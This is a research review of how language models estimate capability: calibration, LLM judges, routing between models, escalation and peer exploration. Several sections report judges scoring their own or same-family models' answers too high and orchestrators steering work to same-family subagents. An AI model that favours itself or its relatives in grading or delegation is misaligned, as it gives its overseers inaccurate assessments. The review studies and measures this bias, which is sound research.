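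Overconfidence depends heavily on how hard the tasks are. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. On average, the models were 88% confident in their answers and right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on difficult logic problems, but nearly all were underconfident on easy science and reading questions. In one test, the models guessed a person's age at death from that person's sex and current age, then estimated the probability that the guess was within a set number of years. For a margin of one year, their average estimate was 34%, but the true probability was about 10%.

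One explanation is that a model's confidence changes less with task difficulty than its success rate does. The same weakness would distort its estimates of other systems. Suppose a judge's estimate is right for a target that succeeds 70% of the time, but its estimates for other targets move only half as far from 70% as their true success rates do. It would give a target that succeeds 40% of the time a 55% chance, and one that succeeds 90% of the time an 80% chance. The judge would overrate weak systems and underrate strong ones even if it had no bias specific to either.

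In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) found that newer models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.0 Flash, still overestimate their success. They had 12 models attempt tasks in eight areas, then rate their confidence, effort, ability and four other qualities from 1 to 10. Effort ratings were less optimistic than confidence ratings and often predicted failure better, particularly on tasks that require reasoning. For each model, the best of the seven ratings had an AUROC 7 to 10 points higher than confidence on average. Picking the best rating after seeing the results inflates this gain, but an orchestrator could easily have a helper rate its effort on a subtask as well as its confidence.

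None of these three studies tests how well models forecast another system's success. They show how much error to expect when a model judges itself, which is the baseline for interpreting its errors about other systems.

### Ranking oneself and others in a guessing game

*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) uses a game to infer what models assume about other players. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, the average will be about 50, so the best guess is about 33. If they all reason this far, the best guess is about 22. Repeating the argument leads to zero, which is the best choice if all the players are perfectly rational and know this about each other. A lower guess therefore suggests that a player expects its opponents to reason further.

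Kim had 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play three versions of the game, each 50 times. The opponents were humans, "other AI models" or "AI models like you". In 21 of the models, typical guesses were clearly lower against other AI models than against humans, and guesses against models "like you" were no higher than against other AI models. The median across these 21 models was 20 against humans and zero in the other two versions. Kim concludes that the models rank themselves above other AIs, and other AIs above humans.

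The evidence that models place AIs above humans is fairly strong, at least for this game, but there is weaker evidence that they place themselves above other AIs. Kim found that only eight of the 21 models had a lower median guess against models "like you" than against other AI models. Twelve had a median of zero in both versions and couldn't go lower. The average guess was lower against models "like you" for 20 of the 21, but mostly by a few points or less.

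The words "like you" may also lower a model's guess because it expects similar players to choose the same number it does, not because it rates models like itself as more capable. A player facing exact copies of itself can expect them all to pick the same number, and zero is the only number that equals two-thirds of itself. Kim also cautions that the results may depend on the wording of the prompt.

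The game measures how rational a model assumes its opponents to be, not how capable it thinks they are at other tasks. A model could expect another system to play perfectly and still doubt that the system can fix a bug. Assumptions about an opponent's rationality also differ from self-preference in grading, where a model favours its own outputs.

Even within the game, it can be wrong to assume that other AIs play perfectly. According to Kim's figures, the 28 models guessed about 8.6 on average when they believed they were playing other AI models. In a game among all 28, the best guess would have been just under 6, so Claude Opus 4's median guess of 8.25 would have been closer than the zero that models such as GPT-5 chose. Among only the 21 models that distinguished AIs from humans, the average was about 4.9 and the best guess about 3.3, so zero would have been closer than 8.25. Kim's prompts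 didn't tell the models which AIs they were playing, so the guesses don't measure how accurately a model would judge a particular opponent.

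## Judging ability from answers and from labels

A judge that can read a system's answers can grade them and use the share it accepts to estimate the system's accuracy, instead of relying on the system's reputation. But without an answer key, the judge's grading mistakes affect the estimate. The judge often also sees a label with the name or type of the system that wrote the answer, and the label can change the grade.

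### From grades to an estimate

Suppose a target answers a fraction a of questions correctly, and the judge accepts a fraction r of its correct answers and a fraction f of its wrong ones. On average,

share accepted = a·r + (1 − a)·f

Target A is right 60% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones. The judge therefore accepts 62% of A's answers, which is close to A's true accuracy because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. Target B is also right 60% of the time, but the judge accepts 95% of its correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones. The judge therefore accepts 77% of B's answers, so B looks 15 points better than A.

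With 100 answers from each target, chance typically moves each estimate by four or five points. With 10,000, it moves them by less than half a point, but the false gap between A and B is still 15 points, so grading more answers only makes that gap look more certain.

A judge's mistakes do less damage when it makes them at the same rates for every target. If it accepts a share r of each target's correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones, the difference between two targets' acceptance rates is (r − f) times the difference in their true accuracy. With r at 90% and f at 20%, a real gap of ten points looks like seven, but the order stays the same. An evaluator who knows both rates can recover a target's true accuracy as (share accepted − f)/(r − f). Measuring the rates requires answers whose correctness the evaluator already knows. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) ran such a check on six judges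 in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*. The judges gave only 73.3% of known-correct answers a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5, compared with 97.5% when they could see the answer key.

A judge can be lenient towards models from its own family without recognising or favouring them. If it grades each answer by comparing it with the one it would have given, it accepts every mistake it shares with the target, so it would estimate its own accuracy at 100%. Models from the same developer probably share more mistakes than unrelated models do.

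### Overrating oneself and one's siblings

In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 500 unsolved questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, so they needed judges that work without an answer key. They tested these judges, which they call validators, on questions with known answers from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test for AI models. The validators judged answers from OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and o3-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

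With simple prompts, the validators greatly overestimated their own accuracy and that of their sibling models. Gemini favoured itself, and OpenAI's models overrated one another. Claude overestimated every model's accuracy. The stronger o3 was still biased, but less so than o3-mini.

The accuracy, precision and recall that Nie and colleagues report for about 500 answers, 13% of them correct, imply these counts.

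| Validator | Answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple prompt | 445 | 59 | 6 |
| o3, simple prompt | 246 | 51 | 14 |
| o3, three-step check | 71 | 22 | 42 |

Based on Claude's verdicts, the models' average accuracy would be 89%. The three-step check lowers the estimate to 14%, very close to their true accuracy. First, o3 infers the question from the answer and compares it with the real question. It then looks for errors of fact and logic, and finally judges whether the answer is correct. o3 runs each step three times, and an answer must pass every run. This procedure largely removed the over-optimism, including the extra overrating of OpenAI's models.

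But the 14% estimate is accurate only because two large errors cancel. The three-step check accepts 49 wrong answers and rejects 42 correct ones. If its error rates were the same on easier questions, it would accept only about 25% of answers from a target that is right 60% of the time. It also doesn't do well on the unsolved questions. Of the 144 questions with an accepted answer, people checked 91 and confirmed correct answers to only 10.

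A biased validator can also rank models in the wrong order. Nie and colleagues compared the rankings from six validators and found that four of the five models came first under at least one of them. Only the strongest validator, the three-step check, produced the true order. A validator that is equally lenient with every model should preserve the order on a large enough sample, so leniency probably varied between the models.

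### Self-preference or better answers

When a judge scores its own answers above those of others, it may be biased, or its answers may be better. In an early study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that the better a model recognised its own text, the more strongly it preferred that text.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, point out that two common ways of measuring the bias are flawed. Comparing a judge's scores for itself with its scores for others confuses bias with quality. Comparing its scores for itself with human scores confuses bias with leniency, since the judge may be generous to everyone. Their method handles both problems by fitting a formula to all the scores at once. In simplified form, it is

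judge's score = leniency + β × human score + γ × own + λ × family + error

"Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, and "family" is 1 if another model from the judge's family wrote it. β measures how closely the judge follows the human scores. Suppose leniency is zero, β is 0.8, γ is 0.25, and people score two answers at 0.5 each. The judge will give 0.40 to an unrelated model's answer and 0.65 to its own, and the difference is the self-preference, γ.

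Spiliopoulou and colleagues applied the method to 5,364 answers from nine models, which also judged the answers. Three people rated each answer on up to six qualities, such as completeness and correctness. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than the human ratings justified, while two older Claude models showed almost no such bias. Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers, mainly on faithfulness to the source text. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, but the Llama and Mistral judges didn't. These effects are small, around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores lie between 0.90 and 1. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were only about 0.02 apart, so the bias could change which one ranks higher.

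The weakness of this method is that γ includes anything the judge notices but the human raters miss. If GPT-4o's answers are more accurate in ways that the raters overlook, GPT-4o will look biased for scoring them correctly. The results were similar when language models' ratings replaced the human ones, but those models could have overlooked the same things.

Questions with verifiable answers avoid this problem. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others on mathematics, factual questions and programming. Models that did better on the tasks preferred their own answers more often, mostly with good reason. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer to a mathematics problem and only one of the two answers was correct, its own was the correct one 97% of the time.

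That figure alone doesn't show that the judge is fair, because a model that solves nearly all of these problems could reach it by always choosing its own answer. Cases where the judge's answer is wrong and its rival's is right are more informative. In such cases on these mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B still preferred its own answer 86% of the time. Reasoning at length before giving a verdict reduced this tendency in the models Chen and colleagues tested.

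Even this isn't clear evidence of self-preference, because a judge that failed to solve a problem may be unable to recognise a correct solution, and might choose the wrong answer whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong or inferior answer with one from another model as a baseline. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods exceeded this baseline, although about half of the individual tests still showed a statistically significant bias.

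On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer with an average probability of 54%, 20 points higher than for other models' wrong answers, but this result comes from only 20 problems. Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the news-summary experiments of Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, and the effect disappeared. GPT-4 was about 20 points *less* likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's.

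Which explanation is right matters for capability estimates, because a judge that can't recognise wrong answers overrates every model that gives them, while one with real self-preference also moves itself up the ranking. But Roytburg and colleagues' baseline may remove some of the favouritism. If a judge accepts its own mistake and accepts the same mistake from a sibling model, the two cancel out in their measure, even though the judge is overrating both models compared with systems that make different mistakes.

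Newer models differ in whether they favour their own answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models compare their own answers with answers that two other models had scored as almost equally good. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in both presentation orders 74% of the time, 31 points above its baseline, which is the rate at which it chose a given answer when comparing answers from two other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer 19% of the time, 23 points below its baseline. Eight models were biased towards their own answers and nine against them, and the stronger models weren't reliably less biased. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a new Claude model shares the bias of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The baseline averages over many pairs of other models, so LongCat may favour a style that its answers happen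 to have, whichever model uses it.

### Averaging over several judges

If different judges favour different targets, averaging their grades should cancel some of the bias. In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had 12 models grade one another's answers from 1 to 10, with names hidden and the order shuffled. Each model's peer score was the average grade from the other 11. On 264 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, peer scores had a correlation of 0.904 with the models' accuracy, compared with 0.538 for the scores models gave themselves. On 611 school mathematics problems, the correlation between peer scores and accuracy was 0.873.

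The difference between peer scores and self-scores reflects both self-preference and how strict each judge is. Each self-score comes from a single judge, and some judges are much stricter than others. A strict model will give itself a low score even if it has no bias towards its own answers. The 12 peer scores come from nearly the same set of judges, so differences in strictness mostly cancel. When Margalit and colleagues corrected for strictness, the ranking of peer scores on questions the models had written themselves barely changed. It would be fairer to compare each self-score with the score from one randomly chosen peer.

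Peer grades are more reliable when averaged over many answers than for individual answers. One of the researchers graded 540 answers to the models' own questions, and those grades had a correlation of 0.52 with the answers' average peer grades. An orchestrator deciding whether to accept one result can't expect peer grades to be as accurate as they are when averaged over hundreds of answers.

Adding judges doesn't correct mistakes they all share. If all the judges have the same misconception, they will all mark a target's correct answer as wrong. Even with high correlations, the panel could overrate every model.

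### Labels with the content held fixed

A grade can also depend on what the judge sees besides the answer. Guerra and colleagues had judges rate the same answer twice, once alone and once alongside six other people's replies to the question. Seeing the replies raised some judges' ratings and lowered others'. A label is much shorter, but it can also change how a model treats the same content.

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) asked four models yes-or-no questions and told them that up to nine friends, human experts or other language models had all given the same answer. The researchers chose that answer at random, so it was correct about half the time, whichever group it was attributed to. The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when nine sources supported it.

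| Questions | Nine experts | Nine language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Advice from friends influenced the models about as much as advice from language models. Without any advice, the models got 10 to 12% of the reading questions wrong, so the unanimous opinion of nine language models misled them on only a few more questions.

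When one expert and one language model disagreed, the tested models rarely changed their answers. When they did, they moved towards the expert 81 to 95% of the time, depending on the type of question. With a friend in place of the expert, they moved towards the friend 28 to 40% of the time. The models thus seem to treat an unnamed language model as less reliable than an expert but more reliable than a friend.

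Relying on the experts was not necessarily a mistake. By design, the labels carried no information, but the models had no way to detect this, and outside the experiment nine agreeing experts are usually right. The results also leave open how a model would treat a named system, because "other language models" could mean strong or weak ones.

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, tested more specific labels. They gave eight orchestrators a choice of four subagents, changed the model name, family or tier (frontier or efficient) shown for each subagent, and tracked how often the orchestrators gave work to one particular subagent. Reversing the family labels, so that relatives of the orchestrator appeared as outsiders and outsiders as relatives, raised this rate from 62% to 78%. Exchanging the model names raised it from 64% to 79%. Reversing the tiers had little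 overall effect on which subagents received work, but it raised the share of tasks in which that subagent was called first from 12% to 34%.

In mixed groups, the subagent from the orchestrator's own family received a share of the tasks about 20 percentage points above an even split. As with same-vendor delegation in *DecisionBench*, this proves favouritism only if another subagent was better suited to the work. The effects of changing labels are stronger evidence, but in Mao and colleagues' examples the available models changed along with the label, so the label may not account for the whole difference.

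Mao and colleagues also tried hiding the identity cues. With Minimax-M3 as the orchestrator, this improved 20 of 24 results, which covered the quality of the subagents' responses, the orchestrator's handling of evidence, and the final outcome in three harnesses. Hiding the cues was the most consistent of the three remedies they tested. Keeping the labels and certifying them as genuine improved only 11 of the 24.

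### When a name is fair evidence

Hiding names worked well for Mao and colleagues partly because, in each task, they made one subagent unreliable for reasons unrelated to its name. The names therefore didn't help in deciding which subagent to trust. Real names do carry information, as Claude's rankings from names alone show, so hiding them removes that information along with the bias.

How much is lost depends on how well the judge can check the answer. Suppose it accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. An accepted answer from a system that is right 90% of the time is correct with a probability of

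(0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 96%

If a system is right half the time, an answer that the judge accepts from it has a 75% chance of being correct. If the judge doesn't know which of the two systems wrote the answer and considers them equally likely, its best estimate is 88%, which is too high for the weaker system and too low for the stronger one. If the judge never accepts a wrong answer, every accepted answer is correct, so knowing the system's name doesn't improve the estimate.

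A name is useful evidence only if it is correct and the judge's beliefs about that system are accurate. If someone swaps the two names in this example, the judge will be 96% confident in answers that are correct 75% of the time. Outdated beliefs can cause similar errors even when the name is correct, because a judge that associates the name with an older, weaker version will underestimate the new one.

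A judge deciding whether to use a single answer should take a reliable reputation into account. But when the judge is measuring ability by grading many answers, reputation biases the grades, and averaging doesn't remove the bias. Suppose two systems are both right 60% of the time, and the judge can verify 60% of each system's answers. If the judge marks all the remaining answers from the famous system right and all those from the unknown one wrong, it will estimate their accuracy at 76% and 36%, and the grades will seem to confirm the reputation that influenced them.

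None of these experiments shows whether true names make a judge's estimates of ability more accurate overall. When Margalit and colleagues revealed the models' names, some peer scores rose and others fell, but the models had written the questions themselves and there was no answer key. To find out whether true names help, an evaluator could have the same judges grade answers of known correctness with true, false and hidden names, then compare their estimates with the systems' actual accuracy. Even with names hidden, a judge may recognise a system by its style.

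An operator can use the information in a system's name without letting the name affect every grade. The judge grades the answers with the names hidden, and the operator then adds the estimate from the name once, at a fixed weight. The updating formula of Shan and colleagues, which gives the starting estimate the same weight as four graded answers, is suitable for this.

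## Choosing a model for a task and learning from the results

Grades and reputations matter when someone acts on them. The simplest example is choosing between a cheap, weak model and an expensive, strong one, which shows the consequences of misjudging what a model can do.

### When a stronger model is worth its price

Let V be the value of a correct result, p_s and p_w the strong and weak models' chances of success on the task, and c the extra cost of the strong model. Using the strong model adds V(p_s − p_w) in value on average, so a router should choose it when

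V(p_s − p_w) > c

Suppose a correct result is worth $1, the strong model succeeds 90% of the time and the weak model 60%, and the strong model costs $0.20 more. Using the strong model adds $0.30 in value on average, for a net gain of $0.10. If a router estimates the weak model's success rate at 75%, the estimated added value is only $0.15, which is less than the extra cost. The router therefore keeps the task on the weak model and loses $0.10 on average.

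A smaller error would have cost nothing. If the router estimates the weak model's success rate at 65%, the strong model's expected added value is $0.25, and the router still picks the strong model. The choice changes only when the estimate passes 70%, and the loss is then $0.10 whether the estimate is 75% or 95%. Overrating both models by the same amount is also harmless because the difference between them stays at 0.30. But a router whose estimates vary only half as much as the true success rates will estimate a difference of 0.15 and wrongly pick the weak model.

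The loss from a wrong choice also can't exceed V times the error in the estimated difference. When the router chooses wrongly, c/V lies between the true difference and the estimated one. The loss is V times the distance from the true difference to c/V, and that distance can't be larger than the error. In the example, the error is 15 points, so the loss is at most $0.15.

Average success rates are enough to pick one model for everything, but not to choose a model for each task. Suppose a strong model succeeds 90% of the time on every task, while a weak one succeeds 90% of the time on half the tasks and 30% on the other half. If each success is worth $1 and the strong model costs $0.20 more per task, then after subtracting that extra cost, always using the strong model yields $0.70 per task and always using the weak one yields $0.60. Using the weak model only for the half it handles well, and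 the strong model for the rest, yields $0.80, but this requires predicting which tasks belong to each half.

### Routers trained on past results

Many early routers learned from records of earlier answers which model to choose. RouteLLM, from 2024, trained classifiers on human preferences to predict which of two models would give the better response. Such a router works only for the models it has learned about. According to *Breaking Model Lock-in* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), adding a new model usually means collecting new preference data and retraining the router.

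Yan and colleagues avoid retraining by using an extended Rasch model that measures difficulty and ability on several scales instead of one. Each new language model answers a small set of "anchor" questions, chosen because they reveal the most about ability, and the system estimates the model's abilities from its answers. A separate predictor estimates the difficulty of each incoming question from its text. This solves the problem of adding new models, but choosing a model for a question still depends on judging difficulty from text, which is much less reliable than ranking models by overall strength.

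Trained routers can beat any single model when the candidates have different strengths. *LLMRouter* compares routers on a pool of 18 models and finds that trained routers score 14.6% higher, in relative terms, than the best single model. When cost is given more weight, simpler routers outperform more complex ones.

### Whether information or reasoning is the bottleneck

A language model can also act as the router. In June 2026, Zhou and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 choose among eight models, including itself, for each of 2,919 coding tasks of nine kinds. The basic prompt contained the task and a short description of each model. Another version replaced the descriptions with a table of each model's average score on each kind of task, calculated from 7,080 other tasks.

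| How the model is chosen | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| At random | 38.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, basic prompt | 41.41 |
| Always Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.83 |
| Lookup rule: the best past model for each kind of task | 47.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with past performance statistics | 47.74 |
| Best model for each task, known in hindsight | 57.00 |

With the basic prompt, Sonnet did worse than always using the strongest model. Its choices hardly changed from one kind of task to another, although the models' strengths differ a lot. Opus 4.6 had the highest average across the separate tasks, for example, but scored only 39.2 at writing tests, while Qwen3-Max scored 82.7. Adding the statistics raised Sonnet's score by 6.3 points, to slightly above the lookup rule's. Telling it only what kind of task it faced didn't help. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in routing is missing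 information, not poor reasoning.

Cost had little effect on these results. In Zhou and colleagues' measure of regret, a full score on a task is worth $10, while even Opus 4.6 costs about one cent per task. Under the routing rule, a score advantage of about a tenth of a percentage point would justify using it.

The statistics clearly helped Sonnet, but other results count against the general claim. When Zhou and colleagues gave all eight models the basic prompt, without statistics, Qwen3.5-Plus scored 46.87. Changing the router model improved the score nearly as much as adding the statistics to Sonnet's prompt. Opus 4.6 was the best coder of the eight but had the lowest routing score, 39.27, which was barely better than random choice. These differences could come from what each model already knew about the candidates, how it used the descriptions, or how it weighed the prompt's instruction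 to prefer cheaper models of similar quality.

More information also made some routers worse. Zhou and colleagues gave seven of the models a memory of past tasks and results, which started with 200 examples and grew as the models worked. MiniMax-M2.7 and Sonnet improved, but the other five scored lower than with the basic prompt, including GPT-5.4, which fell from 45.91 to 40.95. This suggests that missing information wasn't the only problem.

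Some of the information the statistics add may be about the benchmark more than the models. The benchmark scores three of its nine kinds of task, including test writing, with indirect measures of quality supplemented by a language model's judgement. A router can use a table of past scores to see which models do well under this scoring, but it can't work that out from a general description of their abilities.

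*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that the question alone contains too little information. They tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The five best methods on each benchmark were on average only 0.22 points apart, and the best configuration was 10.6 to 29.4 points below a perfect choice in hindsight. One of the best methods looks up similar past questions and picks the model that did well on them. On a larger benchmark, ten times as much training data, larger text encoders and further training raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average.

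Lu and colleagues attribute the shortfall to routers mostly learning which models are strong overall. On four of the benchmarks, questions that only a few models answered correctly made up 9 to 16% of the total but accounted for 53 to 68% of the shortfall. Routers kept choosing the generally strong models on these questions, although the correct answers were spread more evenly across the pool. Lu and colleagues suggest letting the router see part of a model's answer before choosing. However, most of these routers apply formulas to a numerical summary of the question, so the results don't rule out that a language model could do better by reasoning about the question.

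### How much a perfect router could gain

The hindsight score of 57.00 overstates the room for improvement because it comes from one run per model and so includes some luck. A fairer limit is the score from choosing the model with the highest expected performance on each task. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) defines the ideal router this way and notes that an evaluator sees only noisy samples of that performance.

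For models with success rates p₁, p₂ and so on, a router that commits to one model succeeds at most with probability

max(p₁, p₂, …)

whereas the chance that at least one model succeeds, if their results are independent, is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

A hindsight score from single runs reflects the chance that at least one model succeeds, which is usually higher than any router can reach.

In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, Chen (2026) ran three open models 30 times on each problem in MATH-500. The Nemotron Nano and Super models each solved about 96.1%, and Llama 3.3 70B solved 76.2%. Choosing the model with the best record on each problem raised accuracy to 97.40%, from 96.13% when always using Nano. The chance that at least one model was right averaged about 0.6 points higher still. If an evaluator kept only a single run, the apparent ceiling on accuracy from choosing among the models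 ranged from 97.4% to 98.6%, depending on the run.

If each correct answer is worth $1, a perfect router would earn about 1.3 cents more per problem than always calling Nano. Even this figure is probably too high, because Chen chose the best model for each problem from the same runs used to measure its success. Running Nano three times gave at least one correct answer about as often as running each of the three models once.

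The gain from routing depends on the pool of models and the tasks. When one affordable model solves nearly every problem, a router can add little accuracy, though it could still save money if an even cheaper model handled the easy problems. Chen's earlier study of 11 small models on the same problems found that the chance of at least one success was 3.5 points above the best single choice, about six times the gap here. Lu and colleagues found that luck explained little of the shortfall on their benchmark. Replacing single results with the majority result over ten runs lowered the hindsight accuracy only from 82.7% to 81.7%, while the routers scored about 68%.

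### Choosing, checking and remembering

Zhou and colleagues address missing information with a router that learns as it works. It repeatedly chooses a model, verifies the result and stores what it learned.

A weighted vote between some fixed rules and a small language model with 0.8 billion parameters, trained on the separate tasks, decides which model to use. The small model's input includes which model did best on this kind of task and the records of the ten most similar earlier tasks. The chosen model then does the work, and a verifier checks it by running the code, applying any tests in the prompt and sometimes asking a language model to judge. The verifier has no access to the benchmark's hidden tests. The memory then stores the task, the chosen model, the verifier's score and the cost for use on similar tasks later.

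On the 2,919 tasks, this router scored 49.98, 2.5 points more than the lookup rule at almost the same cost. It cost $13.21 in total, compared with $34.02 for always using Opus 4.6.

The benefit of learning is clearer when the tasks change. Zhou and colleagues also tested the routers on 176 longer programming tasks, which require an agent to find its way around a project and fix its own mistakes. Two versions of RouteLLM that had nearly matched the lookup rule on short tasks solved only 21% and 9% of these, while choosing a model at random solved 31%. They chose badly because they relied on what they had learned about short tasks and couldn't update it. The router with the loop solved 62.5%, compared with 57.1% for always using Opus 4.6.

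However, in a later run on the same tasks, GPT-5.4 alone solved 75%, at a lower total cost than the router. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the router's score comes from the earlier results. But it suggests that an operator should check whether one good model is enough before building a router.

The loop also depends on the verifier's accuracy. The verifier's mistakes can make two models look more alike than they are, so the router needs more tasks to tell them apart. If the verifier accepts more of one model's mistakes than the other's, the memory will favour that model, and more experience will only strengthen the error.

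### Handing over partway through a task

A router that decides in advance has seen none of the work. Under *escalation*, a weaker model starts the task and hands it to a stronger one once it expects to fail. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, works out when it should do so. Let b be the weaker model's chance of success given how the work has gone so far, q the stronger model's chance, h the cost of handing over, and m what the weaker model would still spend to finish. If the only alternative is to finish the task, the weaker model should hand over when

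b < q − (h − m)/V

With V = $1, q = 0.9, h = $0.20 and no further cost to finish, the threshold is 0.70, as in the routing example. If finishing would cost another $0.05, the threshold rises to 0.75. A model can also wait for more evidence before deciding, which is sometimes worth more than acting at once.

Shaikh proves that errors in estimating b limit the damage just as they do in routing. If b̂ is the estimate, the average excess cost at this threshold is at most

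V × average of |b̂ − b|

The bound holds only when the threshold is set where the two options cost the same. In Shaikh's counterexample, q = 0.9 and h = $0.15, so the threshold should be 0.75 but is set at 0.5. If the true chance is 0.49 and the model estimates 0.51, it keeps the task and loses $0.26, although its estimate was off by only two percentage points.

A low calibration error doesn't show that the model can tell which tasks to hand over, although Shaikh describes the result as showing that calibration is the main constraint. The bound requires b̂ to be close to the best estimate possible from the available signals. Shaikh therefore recommends the Brier score, which also limits the loss. If the estimate's Brier score is 0.01 worse than the best possible, the average excess cost is at most V × √0.01, or $0.10 when V is $1.

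The most damaging failures are those where the weaker model is wrong but shows no sign of it. In a simulation, Shaikh made 30% of the failing cases look like successes. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The model also escalated fewer tasks, 37% instead of 47%, because the misleading cases gave it no reason to hand them over. Stated confidence would be a risky signal for catching these failures, because models often overrate their own chances as they work.

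Shaikh instead fits a formula to the probabilities the model assigns to each word as it writes. In a small test on 257 programming tasks, a Qwen2.5-Coder model with 1.5 billion parameters could hand any task to a version with 7 billion. The smaller model solved 62.3% of the tasks on its own, and the larger one solved 80.9%. The formula's AUROC rose from 0.51 near the start of an answer to 0.76 at the end, so deciding early saves work but relies on weaker evidence.

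With a threshold of 0.5, the small model handed over 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through. The pair solved 74.7% of tasks while generating slightly fewer tokens (words and word fragments) than the small model did alone. Waiting until each answer was finished before deciding whether to hand over took 41% more tokens than the small model alone, for about the same accuracy. Both models' tokens count equally here, but a larger model costs more per token, so the saving over the small model alone is smaller and may not exist.

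The stronger model solved only 54 of the 97 tasks that the small one failed. Its overall success rate of 81% would therefore overstate the benefit of handing over a task that the small model would fail. Perfect escalation could have achieved a success rate of at most 83.3%. So far, Shaikh has tested only fixed thresholds on these models, and has studied how the losses change with calibration only in simulation.

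### Settling on one model too early

A router that starts without useful estimates of how well each model performs has to learn them by trying the models. Giving a task to a model that turns out to be worse wastes a chance to use the better one. But if the router runs too few trials, an unlucky start can lead it to rule out the better model permanently.

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, July 2026) tested how language models handle this trade-off. An agent gave arithmetic questions to one of two simulated peers. Peer A answered correctly 60% of the time and peer B 50%. Before each choice, the agent saw how often it had asked each peer and how many answers were right. The prompt also warned that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored. The test had 30 runs of 50 rounds for each of three models, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5.

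All three models often settled on one peer within the first few rounds and stayed with it. In many runs, the model chose peer A almost every time or almost never, so it sometimes ended up committed to the worse peer. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two but still often settled early. Qwen2.5-7B sometimes stayed with peer A even when A succeeded only 10% of the time and B succeeded 50% of the time.

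Some wrong conclusions are unavoidable with a difference this small. Even if an agent asks each peer 25 questions, the worse peer will have more correct answers about a fifth of the time. The avoidable mistake is settling on one peer long before collecting that much evidence.

An agent can get stuck with the worse peer if it tries each peer once and then always picks the one with the better record. There is a 20% chance (0.4 × 0.5) that A fails its first question and B gets its first one right. A's record is then 0%, and B's can never fall that low because it already has a success, so the agent never asks A again, however badly B does. Over the rest of the 50 rounds, it gets about five fewer correct answers on average than if it had asked A.

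The *upper-confidence-bound* rule prevents this by giving each peer a bonus for uncertainty. After trying every peer once, the agent picks the one with the highest value of

success rate so far + √(ln t / n)

where t is the number of rounds and n is the number of times it has asked that peer. Suppose that after ten rounds A has one success in two attempts and B has five in eight. A scores 0.50 + 1.07 = 1.57 and B scores 0.63 + 0.54 = 1.16, so the agent tries A again despite its worse record. As the attempts add up, the bonuses shrink and the records decide. In Choi and colleagues' test, this rule mostly chose the better peer while still occasionally checking the other.

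Giving a model the rule's formula helps less than calculating the scores for it. When the peers had success rates of 60% and 40%, Qwen2.5-7B chose the worse peer in most of the last ten rounds in half of the runs. Putting the formula in the prompt lowered that share to 23.3%, and it fell to zero when a separate program calculated the scores and the model only had to choose. This is another exception to Zhou and colleagues' claim, because the model had all the relevant statistics and still couldn't use them well.

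For more realistic tasks, Choi and colleagues propose MACE, a method that uses a formula instead of the language model to choose a peer. The formula predicts how useful each peer will be from its past performance, how much its last answer differs from the agent's own and from the other peers' answers, and how far the discussion has gone. It then adds a bonus that is larger when the agent has little experience of similar situations. Choi and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, the method's total regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T × log T. They also construct a case in which the regret of an agent that never explores grows in proportion to T.

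MACE was tested on a group of GPT-5 and three much weaker models, which could consult one another on difficult science questions. When the models chose for themselves whom to ask, GPT-5 picked Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 interactions. After a learning phase, the group's average accuracy on new questions was 57.6% with MACE, 46.0% when the models chose for themselves, and 43.9% with random choice. But in the learning phase, GPT-5 ended with 66.7% under MACE and 70.7% with random choice, so the benefit went mainly to the weaker models.

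When the four models were closer in ability, MACE reduced regret no more than letting the models choose, since picking the wrong peer then makes little difference. The method also learns from scores based on the correct answers, which an operator usually doesn't have. In practice, a verifier would have to supply the scores, and it would make some mistakes.

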